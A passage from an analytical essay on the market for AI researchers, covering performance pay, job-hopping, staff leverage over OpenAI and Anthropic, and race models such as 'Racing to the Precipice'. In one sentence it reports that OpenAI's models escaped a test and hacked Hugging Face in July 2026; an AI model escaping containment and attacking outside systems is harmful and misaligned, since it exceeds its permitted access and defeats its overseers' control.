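| Pay plus satisfaction, minus the cost of effort | 96 | 120 | 114 |

A company that offered unrecognised stars a salary of 84 and a bonus rate of 6 would attract ordinary researchers claiming to be stars, and pay them 108 for work worth 96. It can deter them by cutting the salary and raising the bonus rate, because a high rate is worth more to someone who produces more. With a salary of 54 and a rate of 9, an ordinary researcher gains nothing by pretending. The star gets 114, more than the 108 she would get from the ordinary contract, but she does half as much testing.

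No company can fix this alone. If it returned its stars to a rate of 6, with a salary low enough to deter ordinary researchers from taking the same contract, the stars would get 108 and leave for a rival. An employer with no rivals would not have this problem. If one researcher in five is a star, it would keep the stars' rate at 6 and lower the ordinary rate to about 5.6, and ordinary researchers would test slightly more. The average loss per researcher, compared with the best possible contracts, would be 0.075, against 1.2 under competition. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an intermediate amount of competition is best, and monopoly falls short because a single employer weakens incentives in order to keep pay down.

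The company may not notice anything wrong, because the star's work is now worth 144 to it instead of 120. The harm falls on the star, whose work is more tiring and less satisfying, and on anyone the testing would have protected. If each unit of testing also spared the public 10 in harm, the public would lose 20 for every star.

The natural remedy is to reward testing as well. *Bonus Culture* includes a version of its model in which employers can measure both tasks, but imperfectly. Effort on the careful task can still fall if its results are much noisier than the other task's, because companies then rely more on the other task to identify talent. Deferred pay and clawbacks would help, but no company can use them as much as it would like. In the model, a cap on bonuses restores the balance unless companies start competing with other perks. Bénabou and Tirole list easier terms for quitting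 as one such perk, and OpenAI offered roughly that when it dropped its vesting cliff.

The model fits some AI researchers better than others. Everyone in the industry knows what Noam Shazeer has done, so competition for him should raise his pay without distorting his work. Distortion is a problem for people whose best work is hidden inside a company. The model may also fit AI pay poorly, since shares that vest over four years reward the value of the whole company rather than one person's releases. Milestone bonuses, like those in Ruoming Pang's Meta package, are closer to the model, depending on what the milestones are. The result also requires the two tasks to compete for effort. If testing an AI system also makes it easier to release, the result reverses and more competition is always an improvement.

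Bénabou and Tirole propose a test that needs only pay data. If performance pay accounts for a growing share of the gap between top and ordinary earners as competition increases, competition has become harmful, but if that share shrinks, it is still beneficial. A shrinking share at AI companies during the bidding war would count against the argument, as would a finding that staff with large performance bonuses test as carefully as their colleagues.

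### Leaving before the results are in

Suppose a researcher leads the training of a model and leaves six months later for a better offer, and a serious flaw emerges after a year. Her former employer struggles to tell whether she or her successor was at fault. Her new employer hired her because of the launch and has already put her in charge of something equally risky. The argument therefore depends on mistakes surfacing slowly, blame being hard to assign after someone leaves, and rivals bidding for researchers before their mistakes are known.

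*Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) models this with managers in finance, where "alpha" means the ability to earn high returns without taking high risks. Managers do not know at first whether they have it. A company can give each of them a safe project, which pays the same whoever runs it, or a risky one, which pays off only if the manager is skilled.

In their numerical example, 40% of managers are skilled. The safe project pays 1. The risky project pays 3 with a skilled manager and 0.5 with an unskilled one. Its average is 1.5, so companies start every manager on it. Companies compete for managers, so each manager earns what employers expect her to produce.

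A manager who stays until the project ends reveals her ability. If she is skilled, she earns 3 in the next period. If she is not, her employer moves her to the safe project and she earns 1. The average is 1.8.

A manager who leaves early reveals much less about her ability, because the outcome then reflects it only 20% of the time and luck the rest. Employers put the chance that she is skilled at 52% after a success and 32% after a failure. Both are high enough that the new employer gives her another risky project, at a wage of 1.8 after a success or 1.3 after a failure, which averages 1.5.

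Leaving early therefore lowers her average pay by 0.3, but it protects her from the drop to 1. Managers who dislike risk enough will leave, and those without skill will keep running risky projects that should have gone to someone else. As a result, companies take more risk when their managers are more cautious about their own pay.

If managers could not leave, companies would learn who was skilled, assign projects accordingly and pay everyone 1.8, so nobody would have a reason to hide their level of skill. This arrangement fails when rivals offer 3 to anyone who proves skilled, because the company can't keep paying 1.8 to the rest. Acharya and colleagues also consider longer careers, and find that where skill is scarce, managers with middling reputations make most of the moves. Those already rated very highly or very poorly have little to gain from hiding.

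In *Seeking Alpha*'s model, the damage comes entirely from employers learning too slowly whom to trust. No one in the model cuts corners because she expects to leave before problems appear, so the paper does not support the further claim that people about to leave are deliberately reckless.

Many failures in AI research show up too quickly for the model to apply. A training run may fail within days, and users often find ways around a new AI system's safeguards soon after its release. The model suits flaws that stay hidden for longer, such as bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Even then, a departed researcher leaves behind code, experiment logs and colleagues who remember what she did, so she gains less by leaving when a flaw can be traced to her work.

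Other assumptions in the model may fail too. If researchers already know how good they are, the best will stay to prove it, and leaving early will start to look suspicious. The model's managers have no savings, whereas a researcher with $10 million from earlier awards has less to fear if an employer discovers that she is mediocre. Moving can also put people in jobs that suit them better. Acharya and colleagues find that this benefit outweighs the harm if enough people start out at the wrong company.

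The model also predicts that companies competing for talent will not penalise people for leaving, because a penalty makes an offer less attractive. AI companies mostly do penalise leavers, who forfeit their unvested shares. Those shares keep researchers at the company while some of their mistakes come to light, but also make it expensive to object. A company that shortens its vesting period so that staff can speak more freely also makes it cheaper for them to leave early.

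The simplest evidence against the argument would be records showing that most serious flaws surfaced while the people responsible were still at the company. Frequent moves would then hide very little. Another test would compare researchers who left mid-project with similar ones who stayed to the end. If the leavers' later projects went just as well, employers would have lost little by not finding out how good those researchers were.

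## The view that scarcity gives researchers power over their employers

A company that pays millions of dollars to hire a researcher stands to lose a lot if she leaves. She could find another job within days, her employer would struggle to replace her, and she may already have enough money never to work again. On this view, her managers have good reason to listen when she complains, and the bidding war strengthens that reason.

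Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues at length that scarcity gives researchers power over their employers. Thousands of people could fill most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an AI specialist once told the author that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown slowly because a doctorate takes years. The essay suggests that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and its author reports that executives agree in private.

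The essay predates Meta's 2025 hiring campaign, and it puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Many more people have since become rich enough to quit. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in vested shares at the offer price could sell $4.5 million worth once the company has published its 2026 results. But the essay also claims that staff have less reason than their bosses to maximise the share price, which is hard to believe of a company where the average employee's stake is worth more than $40 million.

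### Threatening to leave, and leaving

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* supports this view up to a point. Suppose that finishing a safety test would delay a release and cost a company $50 million, and that each senior researcher who quits costs it $10 million. If one researcher threatens to quit unless the company finishes the test, letting her go is cheaper. If eight make the same threat and mean it, ignoring them would cost $80 million, so the company finishes the test.

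A threat to leave only works if managers believe it. They might well doubt the hypothetical researcher with the $30 million package, because she would forfeit $18 million by leaving after a year. They would doubt her much less if they knew that a rival would replace that money. Competition between employers raises the amount a researcher forfeits by leaving, but it also makes it more likely that another employer will cover the loss.

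Now suppose that four of the eight left a year earlier over a smaller dispute, and that their replacements do not care about the test. The other four can threaten a loss of only $40 million, and the company releases the model on time. Hirschman worried about this problem, and his starting point was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who minded most switched first, and they were also the ones who would have complained most if they had had no alternative. Losing their money did the railways little harm because the state covered the losses.

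In Hirschman's account, loyal members try to change an organisation before they give up on it, and their complaints are taken seriously as long as they could still leave. He also considered organisations whose failures harm even people who have left. A researcher who fears that her company will cause a catastrophe cannot escape it by joining a rival, so she has a reason to stay and argue. That reasoning can also become an excuse for staying. Hirschman described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts, where colleagues came to expect their doubts and discount them.

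If Hirschman is right, the bidding war helps most when researchers could easily leave but have not. A company that has already lost its most worried staff may face little resistance, even if the rest receive many job offers.

### Brockman's donation

Several disputes in 2026 suggest that staff have some power. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. But executives also had other reasons to give way in each dispute, and the order of events helps to separate these from staff pressure.

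Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to a candidate's campaign.) The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, and in February it told the New York Times that the money would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

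Brockman called the donation personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June the company published a statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had given employees a preview of the statement. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" about the group becoming a distraction for them. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), summarising the leaked messages, adds that employees had warned of talent leaving for rivals such as Anthropic.

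This is the year's clearest case of staff making a difference in a dispute, because Brockman himself mentioned the effect on them. But he may have been looking for a way out, since the payment was more than two months late when he wrote and he had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

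The practical effect was modest. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July some OpenAI employees promised the Guardrails Alliance more than $200,000 of their own money, about 1% of what Brockman withheld.

### OpenAI and the state bills

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company changed its position in several steps:

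| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| By May | Endorses an Illinois bill that requires outside safety audits of AI models |
| August | Asks California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law that it had opposed |
| 9 September | Supports two California bills on AI audits |

Anthropic also endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed the legislature, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The first California bill sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the second creates a register of auditors by 2029. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) shows that the governor signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the announcement came too late to help them pass.

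OpenAI's own explanation, which a spokesperson gave to Curi, is that the company debates policy internally but ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, likewise cited "a new chapter in AI capabilities" when he announced the company's support for the California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

That explanation is persuasive for August. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links the request to this incident. The hack gave OpenAI plenty of reason to look cooperative, whatever its staff thought.

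The hack cannot explain the Illinois endorsement, which came about two months earlier. Staff pressure might, but sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape the rules in their favour. Endorsing a bill is also easier when a main rival has endorsed it too. Staff probably hastened a change that the executives had other reasons to make, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

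### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The evidence is much thinner for Anthropic. The company fell out with senior officials in the Trump administration earlier in 2026, and Curi writes that its researchers then made it harder to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. She does not say what the researchers objected to or whether they changed any terms. Since the company was already in conflict with the officials, its executives might have resisted the same terms without pressure from staff.

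### The petition

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, up from the early count in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

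This is good evidence that many researchers are worried, but weaker evidence that they have power over their employers. The petition asked the companies for nothing, and many of their leaders agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Both companies' official accounts endorsed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. Huxiu also reports that some academics and people in the industry suspected the leading companies of trying to rewrite the rules to suit themselves.

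At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg came out against the petition's approach on the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI a year earlier, had signed the petition. Few employees would publicly contradict their chief executive on a question this important to the company. Scarcity may well have made it easier for Zhao to do so, but nothing suggests that it changed Zuckerberg's mind.

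### Whether careless companies pay for it in recruits

Researchers could also influence companies without complaining. If they prefer careful employers, a careless company has to pay more to hire the same people and to keep rivals from poaching them.

Suppose every researcher would accept 20% less pay to work at a careful company. If careful companies pay $400,000 a year, a careless one has to pay $500,000, which costs it an extra $50 million for 500 researchers. If extra testing and slower releases would cost $300 million, it is cheaper to stay careless. But if bidding pushes pay at careful companies to $4 million, the careless company must pay $5 million, and its extra cost rises to $500 million. It would then save money by becoming careful.

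The example leaves out why pay rose. Companies bid more for researchers because more money now depends on their work, so a delayed release probably costs more too. If the cost of caution also rises tenfold, to $3 billion, the careless company again has no reason to change. The bidding war therefore helps in this way only if pay grows faster than the cost of being careful.

The argument also requires that companies can't easily fill their jobs with researchers who are indifferent to safety. A company that needs 500 people and can find 500 such researchers pays no premium, whatever everyone else prefers. Companies are less likely to have that option at the very top of the market, where they may need a particular person.

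Researchers must also be able to tell which companies are careful, but outsiders see little of what happens before a release. Even Anthropic's reputation for care is open to dispute. When Jacob Coxon resigned over its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed at the company supported his concerns in public.

#### Jan Leike's move

The standard example is Jan Leike. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control much more capable future AI systems. According to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised and disbanded it in less than a year, after both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic within the month to continue the same work.

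Lazzaro suggested that even engineers who don't especially care about safety might avoid a reckless employer for fear of being blamed later. Anthropic certainly benefited. But when OpenAI lost the leaders of its best-known safety team, it immediately closed the team. That looks more like Hirschman's railway, which lost customers without improving, than like a company correcting its mistakes.

#### What the flows show

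The SignalFire data show that engineers in 2025 were far more likely to leave OpenAI or DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way. Anthropic had also retained 80% of the employees it hired in the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to Nolan.

This is consistent with engineers preferring careful companies, but Nolan lists several other attractions. Anthropic was young and fashionable, gave researchers autonomy, allowed flexible work and made a model that programmers liked. DeepMind's retention was almost as high, perhaps partly because of its non-compete agreements.

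Zeki's more recent figures are another reason for doubt, because almost as many people left DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic. Meta has a much weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic, so money and computing power seem to make up for much of the difference. A better test would be whether recruiting changed after an event that damaged a company's reputation for safety but not its pay or share price.

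#### Amodei's request

When someone turns down a job, the company often does not learn why. Hirschman saw this as a weakness of exit in general, because managers can see that people are leaving but have to guess what to fix. In a post published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had rejected that this was why.

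He had described the same habit at a conference in 2024, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies* (Fore, 2026). He asked recruits to write down their reasons and send them to the competitor. After five such letters, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team that does the same thing.

The idea is sensible and requires almost no sacrifice from recruits. But the evidence that it works comes from Amodei, who benefits when recruits tell the industry how responsible Anthropic is. Rivals are most likely to copy practices that job candidates can see, such as setting up a safety team. Candidates mostly can't see whether a company lets that team delay a profitable release.

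### Who has the leverage, and for how long

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the people a company would struggle to replace are often not the ones who find its safety problems. An engineer who runs pre-release tests may see the worst results and still be fairly easy to replace. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

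Star researchers can use their influence to support less powerful colleagues, and many ordinary employees can act together. But even the Brookings essay accepts that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a dangerous model, because executives control the enormous budgets involved. It adds that when people resign in frustration, others, often with similar ideas, replace them.

Researchers can also use their leverage for aims unrelated to safety. The most forceful use of employee leverage so far came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned after employees threatened to leave en masse. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Two later directors disputed her account, saying they had found him forthcoming. If Toner was right, the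 staff used their power to defeat an attempt at oversight.

A star researcher who can insist on more testing can also insist on less, or on a larger share of the company's chips. Curi notes that any deal an AI company makes with the government or its rivals may now have to satisfy its leading scientists. They could block a bad deal, but also an agreement to slow down.

The power may not last, either. The Brookings essay argues that a small number of committed employees can influence development because building a new model takes many people. If AI systems do most of the work, it will take fewer. This could make the remaining researchers more valuable for a while, since each would direct far more work, but it would weaken everyone else, including many of the people who might notice a problem. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think this change could happen soon.

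Researchers who expect to lose their influence have a reason to use it soon, and to ask for things that would outlast it. A chief executive may keep a promise to them only as long as he needs them. An audit law would not depend on their scarcity, and neither would the board seat for an elected employee that the Brookings essay proposes.

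## Three views on what job-hopping does to shared knowledge

A researcher who changes jobs takes what she knows with her. Some scholars think a whole industry gains when know-how spreads this way. Others expect companies to respond by hiding more. People who worry about an AI race fear that spreading knowledge narrows the gap between rivals and makes them more reckless.

### Know-how that spreads can benefit everyone

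The best-known case for mobility, AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* (1994), compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology region around Boston. Saxenian (1996) summarised the book in *Inside-Out*. The two regions had roughly the same number of technology jobs in 1975. By 1990 Silicon Valley had added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128.

In Saxenian's account, Silicon Valley's engineers changed jobs often and talked freely, so companies that competed hard also learned from each other. Route 128's big companies made nearly everything themselves and prized secrecy and loyalty. The largest, Digital Equipment Corporation, treated people who left as pariahs. Its laboratory in Palo Alto developed advanced chip and software technology in the early 1980s, but headquarters took little notice. Insiders said the work helped Silicon Valley companies such as Sun Microsystems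 more than it helped Digital.

Sun's main early rival was Apollo, a Route 128 company that had pioneered the engineering workstation and by most accounts had the better product. Apollo kept its designs to itself, while Sun published its specifications, bought most of its parts from outside suppliers and charged half as much. Sun pulled ahead in 1987. Competitors could copy its machines, but by the time they did, Sun was selling newer ones.

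Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted this description but doubted that regional culture explained it. He pointed instead to the law on non-compete agreements, which bar a worker from joining a rival for a set time after leaving. Massachusetts enforced these agreements and California did not. The agreements typically last one or two years, long enough for much of what an engineer knows to go out of date.

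Even if mobility helps every company, it needs legal protection because each company does better still by blocking its own leavers. Suppose each of ten companies loses $10 million a year through knowledge that leavers carry away, and that this knowledge is worth $2 million to each of the other nine. When everyone lets staff move, each company gains $18 million and loses $10 million, for a net gain of $8 million. A company that blocks its own leavers while the others don't keeps the whole $18 million. All ten have this incentive, but if they all block, none gains anything. A ban on non-competes helps them avoid this outcome.

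California got its ban more or less by accident. In 1872 it adopted a rule from a draft code written for New York, and the drafters' notes discuss the sale of businesses, not employment.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* gives Gilson some support. College-educated men in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as in California's other clusters. State law explains that pattern better than local culture does. Gilson also noted that companies unhappy with the law could have moved their research elsewhere, but they mostly moved manufacturing.

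Two regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much besides their laws. Gilson himself warned that weaker protection reduces the reward for inventing, and that other states might copy California's law without getting its results. Saxenian and Gilson also judged success by jobs, exports and new products, so someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could accept their whole account and conclude that mobility is dangerous.

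### Companies that fear departures may hide more

A ban on non-competes removes a company's best tool for protecting its knowledge, but the company still has reasons to protect it. Companies in Silicon Valley try to prevent defections just as companies elsewhere do, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They are left mainly with secrecy and lawsuits to protect their knowledge.

Trade-secret law encourages secrecy because it protects valuable information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The measures listed in the legal advice Gilson collected include guards, locked doors, encryption, shredding and logs of who asks for sensitive material. He adds that such measures are expensive and can interfere with the work.

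They can also get in the way of safety. Suppose a fifth of a company's 50 researchers leave each year. If all 50 understand a training method, ten people who know it leave each year, compared with one if only five understand it. But suppose each person who understands the method has an independent 10% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw in it. Someone will almost certainly spot the flaw if 50 people understand the method, but the chance falls to 41% if only five do. Sharing the method with fewer people reduces leaks immediately, but the company may never learn that it missed a flaw.

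The effect on publishing is less clear. A paper reveals the method and shows rivals whom to poach. But if a departing researcher will reveal the method within months anyway, the company loses little by publishing first and taking the credit. Fear of poaching should therefore reduce publication mainly for methods that would stay secret if unpublished.

Data General, another Route 128 company, "repeatedly sued competitors and former employees", according to Saxenian, as quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*. Companies in Silicon Valley sued too. In January 1997, eleven programmers left the database company Informix for its rival Oracle, and Informix sued all of them the next day, according to Oracle's advertisements.

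Trade secret cases are slow and hard to win. A court has to separate an engineer's general skill from her old employer's secrets, and she can hardly forget which approaches failed. A company that sues may also deter engineers it wants to hire. Most Silicon Valley companies eventually accepted high turnover as a normal part of business.

This history fits the secrecy argument rather badly, because companies were more open in the region where people often left than in the one where they seldom did. But Silicon Valley's experience in the 1980s may be a poor guide to frontier laboratories. A workstation maker that bought parts from many suppliers had to share its specifications, whereas a frontier laboratory can do most of the work on a model in-house and has a recipe to protect that may be worth billions.

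### Shared knowledge may tighten a race

*Regional Advantage* treats catching up as healthy, but it might not be in a race to build a dangerous technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, which leaves less time for safety research at that level. Fierce competition also pulls people and computing power towards making models stronger.

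Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a version of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
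|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 |
| c | A team's capability, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| µ | Highest possible capability (a higher µ means that skill matters more, and cutting precautions less) | 2 |
| s | Safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe) | Each team's choice |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind a rival winning) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) | 1 |

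A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here the formula gives exactly 1, so both teams take every precaution. The stronger team wins 0.4 to 0, and there is no disaster.

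If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(e × n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Here that is half its capability, so the stronger team picks 0.7 and the weaker one 0.5. The stronger team still wins, but with a 30% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one knows it is only 0.4 behind. At e = 1 it has nothing to lose, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win, bringing its score close to 1.0. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

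| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster in the example | Average chance over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

Knowledge does the most harm when the teams are close in capability. But if their capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, a leader who knew this would not need to take any risk, while one who knew only its own capability would accept a 10% risk. Full knowledge can also be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. With e and µ both at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability, 67% if they know every team's, and 50% if they know none, which is still the safest case.

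Nobody changes jobs in this model, but a hire is easy to add to the example. A recruit could tell the weaker team how strong her old team is, which would move both teams closer to full knowledge. She could also bring new methods. If these raise the weaker team's capability from 1.0 to 1.3 and both teams know it, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

All this assumes that finishing first is very valuable. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that an AI lead is worth much less because capabilities spread so quickly. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If companies believed that any lead would be gone within months, they would have less reason to cut back on safety to gain one.

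### Why immediate publication could end the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing. In his main example, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing to use to make models more capable. A laboratory that does more research finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But finishing sooner leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

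The main quantity is the reduction in danger that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month's delay:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

There are N = 3 laboratories. The monthly discount rate, r = 0.25%, measures how much a laboratory dislikes waiting. The value of a head start is κ = 0.075 a month, and the prize is a share π = 0.5 of everything the industry stands to earn.

The first part is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second part is 7.5% and reflects the chance of taking the prize from someone else. So a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole race, by about 0.083. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a reduction of that size lowers it by about two percentage points. If a rule set the same pace for everyone,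 a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

Now suppose every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately. All three then work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the second part of the formula disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances the others, so the laboratory has to count all the danger it adds, and the first part falls to 0.25%. The laboratories slow to the pace the common rule would have set. In Gan's calculations, this lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

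Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. At the slower pace, laboratories also spend only 0.06% of their computing on capability research, which is hard to imagine. The figure is so low partly because laboratories in the model earn nothing from better products along the way.

#### The assumptions that matter

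The views differ most sharply on what happens when two laboratories draw level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know they are equally capable drop all precautions and disaster is certain, whereas in Gan's model, laboratories that share a frontier have no reason to hurry.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Knowledge of how capable each team is | The methods themselves, at once and to everyone |
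| Whether a team can pull ahead | Yes, by cutting safety | No, because every advance reaches all the others |
| What each team chooses | How safe to be | How fast to go, with safety effort fixed at 5% of computing |
| Time | A single round | Months, during which safety knowledge builds up |

The second row explains most of the difference. A tie is dangerous if someone can still break it, and harmless if nobody can.

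Poaching looks much more like the dangerous kind of tie. A recruit brings one company what her old employer knew on the day she left, and the old employer's later discoveries stay private. Gan lists three ways real publication would fall short of his ideal: it would be delayed, laboratories would withhold some research, and foreign rivals would read it too. Hiring has at least the first two faults, and to a greater degree. Hiring would begin to resemble publication only if people moved so often that findings spread within weeks.

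Neither model covers knowledge of whether a rival has really slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that would each stop if the other did. Neither goes beyond a certain point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may race on until disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build up a larger lead before anyone responds.

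Staff who change jobs could supply some of this information. A recruit who knows that her old employer has paused a training run might reassure her new one without revealing any methods. But *Racing to Ruin* also finds that getting news faster can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

Racing may itself make companies more secretive, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues. If so, the information that would help them slow down together becomes scarcer just when they need it.

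### Safety know-how and capability know-how

So far, "knowledge" has mostly meant capability know-how, or how to make models more powerful or get the same power for less money. Spreading safety know-how, such as how to test and monitor models, can have the opposite effect on a race.

The two teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 show why. If a shared technique halves the speed that each team loses by taking precautions, a team's score becomes c − s/2. With full knowledge, the stronger team can then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 and still hold off its rival. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

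Some safety know-how, such as how to cut a test machine off from the internet or what to do in the first hour after a model misbehaves, does little to help anyone train a stronger model. Much of the rest is useful both for safety and for training stronger models.

Training from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also turned raw language models into products people would pay for. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred its answers to those of an earlier model more than 100 times its size. A researcher who can use this method well is valuable to a rival whether or not the rival cares about safety.

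Testing for dangerous abilities can likewise help make models both safer and more useful. Testers often have to draw out an ability before they can measure it, as *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out, and someone who is good at this can also get more useful work out of a model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might expose deception, but it could also show developers why a model fails and how to improve it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes more generally that safety advances can make a system more suitable for release.

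One can at least estimate the balance for each technique. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to read and steer concepts inside a model, concludes that its method mainly improves transparency and control, because it nudges the model's behaviour without changing the underlying model. It also warns that the method might make people worry less about deceptive AI and race harder. Researchers are not neutral judges of their own methods, but such assessments seem worthwhile.

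A safety warning can reveal information to rivals even if it describes no technique. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned from this that they needed to act, and rivals learned how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that reveals only the danger, so the rival has to guess how advanced the laboratory is.

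Suppose 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a warning came from one. A warning is worth $10 million to the laboratory that issues it, because it makes a shared accident less likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses $20 million and a less advanced one loses $10 million. Preparing a warning costs between nothing and $50 million, with every amount equally likely.

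With these invented numbers, advanced laboratories report 10% of their dangerous findings and the others report 15%. The rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. Overall, the warnings still make an accident less likely, because a laboratory that gains nothing else from reporting does so only when the benefit outweighs the harm.

If a government then pays $10 million for each warning, laboratories report twice as often. But the rival speeds up after half the warnings, so it reacts this way four times as often as before. Half the warnings still come from advanced laboratories, so an official who studied only the reports would see nothing wrong. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel that reaches fewer people makes rivals less likely to react to each public warning.

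## Does money at stake keep researchers from speaking?

A researcher who is deciding whether to report a danger can put a rough price on doing so:

L = p × (U − B)

L is the researcher's expected loss from speaking, and p is the chance that she loses her job for it. U is the unvested equity she would then forfeit, and B is the buy-out award a rival would pay to replace that equity.

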